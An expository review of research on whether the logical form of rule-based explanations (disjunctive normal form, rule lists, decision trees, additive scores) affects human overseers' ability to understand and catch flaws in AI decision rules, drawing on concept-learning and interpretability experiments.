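# Does the logical form of an explanation affect whether people catch flaws in AI models?

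## Logical form and the overseer's task

Many AI systems make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan or change lanes. Designers who want people to check these decisions often explain them with a rule, a combination of conditions that leads to one output or the other. A rule's logical form is the way it combines its conditions, and two rules with different forms can agree on every case. Researchers in machine learning, psychology and software verification have asked which forms people understand best. Far fewer experiments have tested whether form also affects people's ability to notice that a rule is wrong or dangerous.

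An overseer is a person who must judge whether a model's behaviour or reasoning is correct and safe. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires such people to watch over high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when its outputs or context of use create a risk. It lists three preconditions for monitoring: the right information must be available, and the overseer must detect the relevant cues in it and interpret them correctly. Logically equivalent rules contain the same information, so if their form matters, it must affect detection or interpretation.

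### One driving rule in six forms

One possible rule for a self-driving car is to merge left if the left lane is clear and there is a car either ahead or to the right, and otherwise to stay in its lane. Here L stands for "left lane clear", A for "car ahead" and R for "car to the right".

| Form | The driving rule |
|---|---|
| Disjunctive normal form | (L and A) or (L and R) |
| Factored formula | L and (A or R) |
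| Rule list | If not L, stay. Else if A, merge. Else if R, merge. Else stay. |
| Rule set | If L and A, merge. If L and R, merge. If not L, stay. If not A and not R, stay. |
| Decision tree | L? If no, stay. If yes, A? If yes, merge. If no, R? If yes, merge; if no, stay. |
| Additive score | Merge if 2L + A + R ≥ 3, counting each true feature as 1 and each false one as 0. |

A literal is one feature or its negation, such as L or "not L". A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an "or" of "and" groups, and a formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF) is an "and" of "or" groups. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2002) calls the "and" groups terms and the "or" groups clauses. The factored formula is already in CNF, because the single literal L counts as a clause. It has three literals, while the DNF has four. No equivalent formula has fewer than three, and psychologists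 call this minimum the rule's Boolean complexity.

One true term, such as "the left lane was clear and there was a car ahead", is enough to explain why the car merged. But the DNF has no term to explain a decision to stay. For this reason, Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025) argue in *Interpretable DNFs* that a DNF is interpretable only if its opposite also has a DNF with short terms. The driving rule meets this condition because its opposite is "not L, or (not A and not R)". Those two terms are the "stay" half of the rule set.

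A reader goes through a rule list from the top and stops at the first rule that applies, so each line depends on the lines above it. "Else if R, merge" looks alarming by itself because it doesn't mention the left lane. It is harmless only because the first line has already dealt with every case in which that lane is occupied, so changing the order can make the list unsafe. A rule set has no order, so each rule must state all its own conditions, and a reader can check "if L and R, merge" without looking at the rest. Several rules may apply at once, which is harmless as long as they agree.

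A decision tree is a branching series of questions, or splits, that ends in a decision. This one has three splits in the same order as the rule list, so the two differ in little more than appearance. A tree with more branching would not convert to a list as neatly. Copying out a tree's paths as rules also tends to add unnecessary conditions. One path through the driving tree reads "L, not A, R: merge", although L and R alone determine the decision. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) contains a larger example, a rule list made from a tree's paths, in which one rule uses four literals to decide a case that two would decide.

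An additive model adds up a separate contribution from each feature and compares the total with a threshold. In the driving score, a clear left lane contributes two points and each other feature contributes one. The driving rule can be written as an additive score, though not every Boolean rule can.

| L | A | R | True DNF term | Deciding line of the rule list | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
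| yes | yes | no | L and A | Else if A, merge | 3 | merge |
| yes | no | yes | L and R | Else if R, merge | 3 | merge |
| yes | no | no | none | Else stay | 2 | stay |
| no | yes | yes | none | If not L, stay | 2 | stay |

Three features allow eight cases in all. The six forms agree on every one of them, and the car merges in three.

Suppose an overseer wants to confirm that the car never merges into an occupied lane. In the factored formula, L stands outside the bracket, so the overseer can see this at a glance. The DNF requires checking both terms. The tree and the rule list give the answer at the first step, provided the reader keeps the order in mind. With the score, the overseer has to work out that the total without L cannot exceed 2, which is below the 3 needed to merge. This is a decent reason to expect that form affects oversight, though it comes from introspection and a toy rule.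 Much of the technical literature rests on similar intuitions. Darwiche and Marquis separate languages that we "expect humans to read and write with some ease" from languages that suit machines, but they do not give a formal account of the readable ones. *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map* (Booth, Muise and Shah, 2019) later tested forms from that map on people, with highway driving as one of the settings.

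### What else changes along with form

Changing an explanation's logical form usually changes other things too, and length is the hardest to hold constant. Rosenberg, Brubaker and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI using expressive Boolean formulas*, measure a formula's complexity by counting its literals and operators. By that count, the factored driving rule scores 5 and the DNF version scores 7. If readers did better with the factored version, the reason might be the bracket or just having two fewer symbols to read. Experimenters cannot always equalise the lengths, because some rules are short in one form and much longer in another.

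One remedy is to hold the logical form fixed and measure how much other features matter. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) did this with rule sets in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. They recruited 900 people online and gave them rules about meals and medicines for invented aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They kept the colours and screen layout constant. Newly defined concepts added about 20 seconds to response times, greater length about 10, and repeated conditions a few seconds at most. When a concept had its own name and line instead of being spelled out inside the rules, people took roughly 8 seconds longer in the meal version and 13 in the medical one. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because the instructions put accuracy before speed. A study that compared a rule list with named concepts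 to a rule set without them could therefore find a sizeable difference in response time that had nothing to do with whether the rules were ordered.

The wording and layout of an explanation can also vary. "Merge unless the lane is occupied or the road around you is empty" has the same content as the rules above but probably takes longer to understand. In pilot work, Lage and colleagues found that people seemed to follow a rule set more easily when it was written as separate lines than as a paragraph, even though the logic was the same.

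Explanations can also differ in content, meaning the cases that a rule covers. If researchers train a decision tree and a rule list on the same data, the two models will usually disagree about some cases. People who read them are then judging different policies, one of which may be more sensible. A fair test of form needs equivalent rules, as in the driving example, or at least a way to account for the disagreement.

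### What an overseer may have to do

"Understanding" a rule covers several tasks. The simplest is applying the rule to a case to get a decision. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, described a similar task, forward simulation, in which a person sees an explanation and a case and predicts the model's output "regardless of the true output". The two tasks are the same when the rule is the model. They differ when the rule only approximates a more complicated model, and then much depends on fidelity, which is how often the explanation's output matches the model's. An overseer can read a low-fidelity explanation perfectly, whatever its logical form, and still learn little about the model.

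Doshi-Velez and Kim also described counterfactual simulation, in which a person says what change to a case would change the output. For example, the driving rule keeps the car in its lane when the left lane is clear and no other car is nearby, but a car ahead or to the right would make it merge. Lage and colleagues used an easier variant that only asked people whether a given change would alter the output, but accuracy was still lower than on ordinary simulation.

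In another common task, people judge whether an output follows from the rule. Lage and colleagues call this "verification", while Waterschoot and Tintarev (2025), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, call it "error detection", which can cause confusion. They showed 271 people restaurant recommendations for groups of five in which one member's tastes differed from everyone else's. The recommender used one of three voting rules, such as picking the restaurant with the highest total rating, and participants had to say whether a given recommendation was correct under that rule. A participant could answer every question correctly and still think the rule unfair to the member with different tastes. The task therefore tests whether people notice mistakes in applying a rule, but not whether they see problems with the rule itself. Explanations did not affect the combined understanding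 score, though the choice of voting rule did, and a follow-up analysis suggested looking at each type of question separately.

For safety, detecting a flaw means judging whether the model, rule or line of reasoning is itself wrong or unsafe. The overseer needs a standard from outside the rule to do this, such as "never merge into an occupied lane". Few researchers have tested people on this task. *STL* (2023), an experiment with formal specifications, reports that its team knew of no earlier study of how people validate a system's safety from such specifications.

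Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, tested a restricted version of the overseer's task, which was to decide whether a model relied on a feature it should not have used, such as gender in a loan model. They compared this with forward simulation (predicting the model's outputs) and counterfactual simulation (answering "what if" questions about the model). Faithfulness, the accuracy with which an explanation reflects what the model does, mattered for spotting the forbidden feature and for forward simulation, while robustness mattered for counterfactual simulation. The explanations were importance weights attached to features, so the study provides no evidence about the effects of "and", "or" or rule order. Its results do make it risky to assume that the best explanation for one task is the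 best for another.

Finally, an overseer may have to locate the error by pointing to the exact step or rule that is wrong. People can sense an error but blame the wrong line. Rule lists are especially hard because the error may be in the order of the rules, even when each rule looks reasonable on its own. Whoever scores the test must therefore decide beforehand which location counts as correct.

### Hits and false alarms

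An experimenter can score flaw detection by counting hits and false alarms. Suppose people inspect 100 rules, of which 50 are flawed and 50 are sound. A hit is a flawed rule that they flag, and a false alarm is a sound rule that they flag. The counts below are invented.

| Readers | Flawed rules flagged (of 50) | Sound rules flagged (of 50) | Correct judgements (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 45 | 25 | 70 |
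| Trusting | 25 | 5 | 70 |
| Flag everything | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Scoring readers only on hits would rank those who flag everything first, even though they don't distinguish flawed rules from sound ones. Scoring only on accuracy would rate the suspicious and the trusting readers as equals, although the suspicious readers miss 5 flawed rules and the trusting readers miss 25. Which group is preferable depends on the job. If only 50 rules in 1,000 are flawed, the suspicious readers will catch 45 of them but raise 475 false alarms, while the trusting readers will catch 25 and raise 95 false alarms. An organisation that has to investigate every alarm may soon find the suspicious readers unacceptable.

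Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates two quantities in such data, sensitivity and the criterion. Sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F), measures how well a person can tell flawed from sound. H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. The criterion, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], measures how much evidence a person needs before raising a flag. In the invented data, both groups have a d′ of about 1.28, but their criteria are −0.64 and +0.64, so they differ only in how readily they flag. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply this framework to overseers who must catch inaccurate or unfair outputs.

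The way an AI's help is presented can change how much evidence people need before they say yes, even when their accuracy stays about the same. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, and others had various kinds of help from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But people who saw a recommendation from the AI needed less evidence to say that the theme was there, while those who could explore the evidence without a recommendation kept about the same threshold as people with no help. Knowledge of the task improved sensitivity but had no effect on the threshold. The study varied the type of assistance, not logical form, so it applies here only as a warning about measurement. A new form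 of explanation might also make overseers more trusting or more suspicious without making them more discerning, and a single accuracy figure would not show the change.

### Applying a rule and noticing that it is bad

Without L, the driving rule becomes "merge if there is a car ahead or to the right", which has two literals and is easier to use than the original. A reader could predict its output in all eight cases, say which changes would alter each decision, and confirm that every output follows from the rule. Yet in three of those cases the car would drive into an occupied lane. None of the questions prompts the reader to object, because applying a rule requires only the conditions on the page, and the flaw here is a missing condition.

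The best-known experimental evidence for this gap is in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), which reports four experiments with 3,800 participants. They estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model, which is additive because it multiplies each feature by a weight and sums the results. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its weights or a black box. The predictions were identical throughout, so only the presentation varied. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output. Yet in the first experiment, people who saw the weights were less likely to correct the model when it badly overpriced two unusual apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. Too much information seems to have been the cause, since the difference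 almost disappeared when the researchers added a note pointing out the unusual apartments. Participants also corrected the model better in an experiment in which they made their own estimate before seeing its prediction.

The study is limited as evidence about flaw detection because it measured only how far people's estimates moved away from the model's. It did not ask people to say whether the model was wrong, or count false alarms, and the mistakes concerned particular apartments. It also compared a visible model with a hidden one and did not compare logical forms. Still, it shows that a single change in presentation can help people predict a model while making them worse at correcting it, so how well people predict a model is not a safe measure of how well they catch its flaws.

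Other papers also point to limits in testing people on how well they predict an AI's output, a task called forward simulation. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) used this task but acknowledges that it captures only what participants can predict and misses other parts of understanding. In the experiments reported in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020), people trusted and preferred one style of explanation when predicting the AI's decision, and another when making the real decision with the AI's help.

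Comprehension still matters. An overseer who reads the driving rule list as if it had no order will see "if R, merge", conclude that the car ignores the left lane, and reject a sound rule. With a different list, the same misreading could lead the overseer to approve a dangerous rule. If people have trouble applying a form, that is a fairly good reason to expect them to have trouble judging it. Finding it easy to apply is a much weaker reason to expect them to judge it well, since the easiest rule in the driving example caused the crash.

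## Experiments on learning rules from examples

Psychologists began studying which rules people find easy decades before AI models needed explaining. In the usual experiment, participants look at objects that do or don't belong to a category and try to work out what separates the two groups. The category is a Boolean concept, which means it is defined using only yes-or-no features joined by "and", "or" and "not". Participants then sort objects into members and non-members, and the experimenter counts their mistakes. This tests comprehension rather than flaw detection, because participants don't have to judge whether the category is a good one.

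### The six types of Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins

Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins published the best-known experiments of this kind in 1961. They used eight objects that differed in three features with two values each, such as shape (square or triangle), colour (black or white) and size (large or small). Four objects belong to the category and four don't. There are 70 ways to choose the four members, but most repeat another choice's pattern with the features swapped or their values reversed. "All squares" and "all black objects", for instance, are the same pattern. That leaves six patterns, which psychologists call types I to VI.

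| Type | Members of the category |
|---|---|
| I | All squares |
| II | White squares and black triangles |
| III | Small squares, and large white objects of either shape |
| IV | Objects with at least two of these features: square, white, small |
| V | All squares except the large black one, plus the large black triangle |
| VI | Objects with exactly one or all three of these features: square, white, small |

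Type I depends on a single feature. Type II depends on two, and neither is useful without the other. Morgan and Johansen (2020) point out in *Comparing methods of category learning* that in types III, IV and V, a rule about one feature correctly sorts all but two of the eight objects. The rule "squares belong" does this for all three types in the table. In type VI, even knowing two of an object's features doesn't help predict whether it belongs.

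*The acquisition of Boolean concepts* (Goodwin and Johnson-Laird, 2013) describes how Shepard and his co-workers varied their procedure. In one study, participants saw objects one at a time, guessed whether each belonged to the category, and gradually learned the category. In two others, they saw all eight objects at once with the members marked, and had to remember the category and put it into words. Some materials were geometric shapes and others were everyday objects. The order of difficulty hardly changed. Type I was easiest, then type II, then types III, IV and V at about the same level, and type VI was hardest. All six types have the same number of members, so the differences in difficulty must come from how the members relate to one another.

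### Boolean complexity

In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, Feldman (2000) argued that people learn a category by compressing it, and that the difficulty of a concept is proportional to its Boolean complexity, the number of literals in its shortest formula.

To find that number, one can begin with a DNF that lists every member in full. Each type has four members with three features, so the list always has 12 literals. ("Triangle" counts as a literal because it means "not square", and the same goes for the other pairs.) The list for type I is:

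(square and white and small) or (square and white and large) or (square and black and small) or (square and black and large)

The first two terms differ only in size. Every object is either small or large, so the two terms reduce to "square and white". The last two terms reduce to "square and black" in the same way. These two results differ only in colour, so they reduce to "square", which takes the formula from twelve literals to one.

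The list for type II is:

(square and white and small) or (square and white and large) or (triangle and black and small) or (triangle and black and large)

Dropping size from both pairs leaves "(square and white) or (triangle and black)". That formula has four literals, and removing any of them would make it include the wrong objects.

Type VI barely shrinks at all. Its members are the small white square, the large black square, the large white triangle and the small black triangle. Any two of them differ in two features, so no feature ever drops out. The only saving comes from mentioning each shape once instead of twice:

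(square and ((white and small) or (black and large))) or (triangle and ((white and large) or (black and small)))

This has ten literals. Feldman arrived at six for each of types III, IV and V, so his full series was 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which matches the order of difficulty exactly. No efficient method is known for finding the shortest formula in general, and he relied on approximate techniques such as factoring, which later caused problems.

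Boolean complexity is a property of a concept and does not depend on which formula expresses it. The 12-literal list for type I and the word "square" both have a Boolean complexity of 1 because they pick out the same objects. All six versions of the driving rule have a Boolean complexity of 3. The measure may therefore help predict which policies people will find hard, but we cannot use it to predict whether they would do better with a tree or a rule list for the same policy.

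### Feldman's 41 types

A match with six types could be luck, so Feldman tested 41, including the original six. These were all the types with three or four features and two, three or four members. Under the driving rule, which has three features, the car merges in three cases, so the rule's pattern was among the 41.

Participants learned to recognise species of "amoeba" whose nuclei varied in shape, size, shading and number. For each species, a screen showed every possible amoeba, with the examples in the top half and the rest in the bottom half. Participants had 10, 15 or 20 seconds to study it, depending on the family. They then saw all eight or sixteen amoebas again, one at a time, and pressed a button to say whether each belonged to the species. Each person saw every type in one of the six families, and the groups for the families had 20, 22, 27, 44, 45 and 57 people.

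Feldman used each type in two versions, except in the family where half the amoebas were members. In one version, the smaller set of amoebas was the species. In the other, he reversed the labels, so the larger set was the species. Reversing the labels doesn't change the Boolean complexity, since a "not" in front of a formula adds no literals, but people were more accurate when the smaller set was the species. Feldman called this factor parity.

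Accuracy fell as complexity rose. Complexity and parity together explained about half the variance in accuracy (R² = 0.50). Goodwin and Johnson-Laird put parity's share at almost 20 per cent, which leaves roughly 30 per cent for complexity. Within single families, the R² for complexity ranged from 0.37 to 0.98, though two of the families contain only three types, and a line can easily fit three points closely by chance. Feldman accepted that much of the variance remained unexplained, especially for concepts with four features and for those where the larger set was the species, and attributed it to unknown strategies. His result is solid evidence that logical structure matters to learners, but it falls short of the "law" he called it.

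Parity also offered a new explanation for an old finding, that people learn "and" concepts more easily than "or" concepts. Of the four combinations of colour and shape, "black and square" covers one and "black or square" covers three. "Black or square" leaves out only the white triangles, which form an "and" concept, "white and triangle". The two kinds of concept therefore divide the objects in the same way and differ only in which side counts as the category. On this account, "or" concepts are harder because the category is the larger group, not because "or" itself is hard. If the same were true of overseers, they might find it easier to learn when the car merges (three cases) than when it stays in its lane (five), although results on classifying amoebas are weak evidence for that.

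Later work extended the idea beyond yes-or-no features. *Categorization Under Complexity* (Fass and Feldman, 2002) tested regular and irregular two-dimensional concepts and found that description length gave a good account of how well people learned them. *Subjective Complexity of Categories Defined over Three-Valued Features* (Aitkin and Feldman, 2006) used red, blue and yellow triangles, squares and circles. Boolean complexity doesn't extend easily to features with three values, so the study used a related measure called algebraic complexity. This measure describes a category by the regularities that hold for its members, such as "if it is red, it is not a circle", and counts the literals needed to state them all.

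Fourteen students each learned 54 categories. They did worse on the more complex ones, but complexity explained only 6 per cent of the variance in one family of categories and 11 per cent in the other. The earlier figure was probably higher partly because the amoeba analysis used averages over many people, which removes much of the noise. Judging by the degrees of freedom, Aitkin and Feldman analysed each student's scores separately. The parity effect went in the same direction as before but wasn't significant. Aitkin and Feldman suggested that the two sets of objects were too similar in size for the effect to show.

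### Shorter formulas and mental models

The amoeba study did not always find the shortest possible formulas. *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts* (Vigo, 2006) found shorter ones for some of the six types, using a procedure based on the Quine–McCluskey method, a standard way of simplifying Boolean formulas. For Type III, taking out "square" first leads to "(square and not (black and large)) or (triangle and white and large)", with six literals, but pairing the members differently gives "(square and small) or (white and large)", with four. With the corrected lengths, complexity no longer predicts the order of difficulty, the result that had made the theory so attractive.

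Goodwin and Johnson-Laird favour a different measure, the number of "mental models". On their theory, people think of a concept as a set of possibilities and merge those that differ only in a feature that doesn't matter. For example, if a disease causes fever and a rash, with or without a headache, two possibilities become one. A concept is harder when more possibilities remain. Counting these possibilities is close to counting the terms in a simplified DNF, whereas Boolean complexity counts literals in the shortest formula of any form.

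| Type | A shortest formula | Feldman's count | Corrected count | Mental models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| II | (square and white) or (triangle and black) | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| III | (square and small) or (white and large) | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| IV | (small or (square and white)) and (square or white) | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| V | (square and not (black and large)) or (triangle and black and large) | 6 | 6 | 3 |
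| VI | the ten-literal formula given earlier | 10 | 10 | 4 |

By the corrected count, type III should be as easy as type II, which is not what the classic experiments found. Counting mental models doesn't solve this problem, because both types have two models. The amoeba data are better evidence for mental models. The number of models explains 57 per cent of the variance in those data, compared with about 50 per cent for algebraic complexity and about 42 per cent for a measure of how similar a concept's members are to one another. The lead is modest, and Goodwin and Johnson-Laird developed the model theory themselves. When they put mental models and algebraic complexity into the same analysis, each explained some variance that the other did not.

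A more basic objection is that people may not look for the shortest formula. Lafond and colleagues (2007) revised the complexity values of 148 of the 253 concepts in Feldman's later catalogue. In their new experiments, participants used rules that were longer than necessary. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird report something similar from a task in which participants described when a light controlled by three switches came on. Only 2 per cent of the descriptions were minimal Boolean formulas, and most were lists of alternatives joined by "or".

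Many participants also used words that don't appear in Boolean formulas. One described the light as on when two switches were "in the same position", which states a type II rule without "and" or "or". Another description was that the light came on when the switches were "all on or all off". Every theory predicts that this concept is hard, but people found it easy. A designer who writes every rule with "and", "or" and "not" may be leaving out wording that readers would choose themselves.

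### When type II is no longer easy

Much of type II's advantage comes from the stimuli used. Nosofsky and Palmeri (1996), in *Learning to classify integral-dimension stimuli*, tested 288 people on the six types using features that are hard to perceive separately, like the brightness and saturation of a colour. Type II was harder than types III and IV, the reverse of the usual result. Kurtz (2005), in *Abstraction versus Selective Attention in Classification Learning*, also found that type II lost its advantage over type IV when the stimuli were harder to analyse into parts.

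A type II rule uses two features and ignores the third. Even with ordinary shapes, colours and sizes, how well people learn such a rule depends on which feature is irrelevant. *REFRESH*, a paper on modelling these biases, reviews three experiments in which type II had an advantage only if size was the irrelevant feature, and two in which it had one only if shape was. Further experiments found that people do better on type II when the two values of the irrelevant feature look alike, presumably because they are less distracted.

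In *Human learning of elemental category structures*, Kurtz, Levering and colleagues (2013) went furthest in challenging the classic order. Morgan and Johansen report that Kurtz's team tried a variety of manipulations, found several that changed type II's rank among the types, and questioned whether its usual rank was universal. Initial instructions can also shift the order. A participant told to look for a rule will presumably find "white squares and black triangles" sooner than one who just starts guessing.

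Morgan and Johansen ran into the same difficulty. They taught types I, II, V and VI to 120 students with pictures of rocket ships that varied in wing width, stripe length and booster size. Half the students learned to name each ship's category, and the other half saw the category name and predicted a missing feature. Everyone went through the eight ships 40 times, but performance was fairly poor on every type except I. Students who learned to name the categories did significantly worse on types II, V and VI than participants in a standard replication with the classic shapes. Morgan and Johansen concluded that the classic shapes are unusually good at prompting short verbal rules. For example, "white square" is easier to say and remember than "narrow wings with a short stripe."

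Type I is reliably the easiest to learn and type VI the hardest, but the order of the types between them varies. This suggests caution about small differences in complexity between explanations of AI systems. A rule about "left lane clear" and "car ahead" uses features that people can name and separate. If the features were harder to tell apart, people might find the same logical structure much more difficult.

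### What people might hold in mind

Accuracy scores show which concepts are hard, but they don't directly show the form in which a person holds a rule. A learner who sorts type V correctly might be using a formula, a tree, a rule with exceptions, or no rule at all. According to exemplar theories, people use no rule and instead store individual examples and compare each new object with them. These theories predicted the reversal that Nosofsky and Palmeri found, which is some evidence for them, at least when features are hard to separate.

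RULEX, a model that Nosofsky, Palmeri and McKinley published in 1994, combines a rule with exceptions. A RULEX learner tries the simplest rules first and stores exceptions only if it needs them. For type V, it would settle on "squares belong" and then memorise the large black square and the large black triangle as exceptions. Written out, this would look like a short rule list with the exceptions at the top. The model explains the six types well, and Lafond and colleagues found that its sequence of guesses could account for why their participants used longer rules than necessary. But Goodwin and Johnson-Laird see no simple way to extend it to the amoeba data.

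Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008), in *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning*, also thought RULEX hard to extend to more complex concepts, and objected that it has too many adjustable parameters. In their own model, a grammar generates every possible rule as a DNF, and the learner assigns each rule F a probability by Bayes' theorem:

P(F | examples) ∝ P(F) × P(examples | F)

P(F) is the probability of rule F before the learner sees any examples, and it falls roughly exponentially with the number of symbols in the rule. P(examples | F) falls exponentially with the number of examples the rule gets wrong, but never reaches zero, because the model allows for outliers.

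Type V illustrates the trade-off between a rule's length and its accuracy. The short rule "squares" has one literal and misclassifies two of the eight objects. The DNF rule "(square and white) or (square and small) or (triangle and black and large)" has seven literals and classifies all eight correctly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each extra literal halves a rule's probability and each misclassified example divides it by four. After one look at the eight objects, the longer rule's six extra literals have divided its probability by 2⁶ = 64, while the short rule's two errors have divided its probability by 4² = 16, so the short rule is four times as probable. After a second look, the short rule has made four errors, which divide its probability by 4⁴ = 256, so the longer rule is now four times as probable.

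Goodman and colleagues found good agreement between the model and people's judgements in several experiments, including some with seven-feature concepts. If people do reason like this, someone who has watched an AI system only briefly would be right, under the model, to settle on a simple account of its behaviour and treat an occasional misfit as noise. In a safety check, however, that misfit may be the dangerous case.

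Bradmetz and Mathy (2008), in *Response times seen as decompression times in Boolean concept use*, studied how long people take to apply a rule they have already learned. They reasoned that if learning compresses a set of examples into a rule, then applying the rule means decompressing it, and some objects should need more decompression than others. Their model builds on decision trees. It assumes that a separate "agent" in working memory holds each feature, and it measures how much the agents have to communicate before the answer is certain. In the driving tree, for example, one question is enough if the left lane is occupied, but it takes three if the lane is clear and there is no car ahead.

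Three experiments, with 65, 49 and 84 students, measured response times for concepts with two and three features. In the best-fitting version of the model, people check features one at a time in a fixed order. This version also fitted better than an exemplar-based model. The result is modest support for the idea that people mentally represent concepts as something like a tree, at least when the concepts are very small. It doesn't show that people would read a printed tree more easily than a printed formula.

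Every theory based on length also depends on which logical operations count as basic. For example, saying that something is red or square but not both takes four literals with only "and", "or" and "not". It takes two if people treat "exclusive or", which means one or the other but not both, as a basic operation. This choice can change the predicted order of difficulty. With exclusive "or", type VI shrinks from ten literals to three, which would make it easier than type III. No experiment with the classic materials has found anything like that. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird use this as an objection to Boolean complexity, since they see no good reason to leave exclusive "or" out.

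Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016), in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, tested which set of basic operations best predicts people's answers as they learn concepts. The length of a concept's description depends on which operations are available, so each set predicts a different pattern of learning. The researchers taught people more than 100 concepts, some of them Boolean, such as "red or green", and others that involve relations among objects, such as "has the same shape as another object in the set".

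People's answers fitted best with a large, partly redundant set of connectives, together with quantifiers such as "all" and "there exists" that range over objects. A minimal set fitted badly. People don't seem to build concepts from a single operation, "not both", even though it is in principle enough to build every Boolean concept. This agrees with the descriptions in the switch experiment, where people used whatever expression was convenient. It also weakens the assumption of Goodman and colleagues that people build every rule as a DNF. New work on people and machines, including *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) and *Cognitive Thermometers* (2026), continues to draw on these papers.

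### The order of examples

The order in which people see examples can affect how easily they learn a concept. Mathy and Feldman (2009) reported that a rule-based order helps, where examples that fall under the same part of the rule are kept together. For type II, a learner might see all the white squares and then all the black triangles, so that each half of the rule is easier to notice.

Order can also affect what people learn, not only how fast they learn it. *The influence of presentation order on category transfer* describes an experiment with a standard set of nine training items, five in one category and four in the other. People can learn this set through rules or through similarity, and how they classify new items afterwards suggests which they used. The experimenters grouped the items by subcategory in one condition to encourage rules, and in the other chose an order meant to encourage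 learning by association. The order influenced the kind of knowledge people formed. The timing of exceptions also seems to matter. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026) cites a study which found that adults, but not children, learn categories better when the exceptions come late.

The order of cases could matter to overseers who learn about a system by watching it. If the first hundred decisions are all routine, they will probably form a simple rule before they see an exception. This may help them learn the system's usual behaviour efficiently, but these studies didn't test whether it also makes people quicker to recognise a bad exception. The order of cases is also a different matter from the order of rules in a written list.

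### From learning a rule to reading one

Participants in these experiments had to find the rule from cases, whereas an overseer with a written explanation already has the rule and must apply it to cases. Type VI is hard to learn in large part because learners have to discover that there is a pattern at all. Someone who reads "exactly one or all three of these features" doesn't have to discover the pattern, but still has to count the features correctly when applying the rule.

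*When instructions don't help* (Rosedahl, Serota and Ashby, 2021) found that telling people the best strategy improved learning when the category followed a rule, but not with "information-integration" categories, in which people have to combine several features in a way that is hard to put into words. Most of the rules in this report are of the first kind, so a written version should spare readers some of the difficulty that learners faced. The order of difficulty for learners is therefore a doubtful guide to the order for readers.

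Reading also causes its own mistakes. In an experiment described by Goodwin and Johnson-Laird, people read the definition "It's red and it's square, or else it's red." Most participants said that a red square was an instance. But "or else" means that exactly one of the two parts is true, and both are true of a red square. The only instances are red things that aren't square. People seem to picture what makes each part true and forget that the other part must then be false. They did well on control descriptions of similar length and structure that didn't prompt this error.

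An overseer who made this mistake would believe that a rule allowed a case it excluded. Familiar content helped more people answer correctly. When the first part became "it's red and it's green", they knew that a thing of one colour cannot be both, so they ruled out a possibility they would otherwise have accepted. The task still tested comprehension, since participants only had to list what the definition covered.

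## Experiments on reading logically equivalent formulas

The "or else" mistake came from the wording of one definition. Testing whether logical form in general makes rules hard to read requires writing the same rule in several equivalent ways and comparing how well people understand each version. Booth and colleagues did this in 2019 with eight versions of each rule. Around the same time, a team from Harvard and Google kept the form fixed and varied the length and vocabulary of rule sets. Both groups measured comprehension, and neither asked people whether a rule was bad.

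### A claim about readable forms

The eight versions came from knowledge compilation, a branch of AI in which a program translates a formula once, often with a lot of computation, so that it can answer many later questions about the formula quickly. Darwiche and Marquis ranked more than a dozen target forms by how compact they are and by which questions a computer can answer quickly from them. The properties that speed up the computer usually make the formula longer.

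In the map, Darwiche and Marquis also identified CNF and certain if-then rules as forms that people read and write, and claimed that the forms most powerful for machines are unsuitable for people to write or interpret directly. Booth and colleagues knew of no systematic study that had tested these claims.

Other researchers favoured DNF. In 2017, Hayes and Shah built a system that summarises a robot's control program as a DNF, and DNF has become a standard way to model decisions in marketing research. Booth and colleagues therefore predicted that people would read DNFs faster, more accurately and more confidently than the alternatives.

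### Eight versions of each rule

The experiment used three settings: highway driving, emergency triage (deciding how urgently patients need treatment) and chopsticks, a hand game a little like tic-tac-toe. For each setting, the researchers programmed a good agent, which behaved sensibly though not always optimally, and a faulty one. They ran the agents in simulation, recorded what each did in every situation, and used a DNF to summarise when it took each action.

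The good driving agent's summary for merging left was the familiar driving rule, (L and A) or (L and R). The faulty agent could cause a crash because it merged if there was a car to its left and its exit was not next, or if there was no car ahead.

Software then translated each DNF into the other forms. Multiplying out the driving rule, for example, gives "L and (L or R) and (A or L) and (A or R)". The two middle clauses are redundant because L alone makes both true, so a simplifying program can reduce the formula to the CNF "L and (A or R)". Other translations gave the formulas properties that help computers. The table lists these properties, along with negated connectives, which Booth and colleagues added because the original map leaves them out.

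| Property | Requirement | Formula with the property | Formula without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable | The parts of an "and" share no features | L and (A or R) | L and (L or A) and (A or R) |
| Deterministic | No two parts of an "or" can be true together | (L and A) or (L and R and not A) | (L and A) or (L and R) |
| Decisive | Every "or" splits on whether a single feature is true | L and (A or (not A and R)) | (L and A) or (L and R) |
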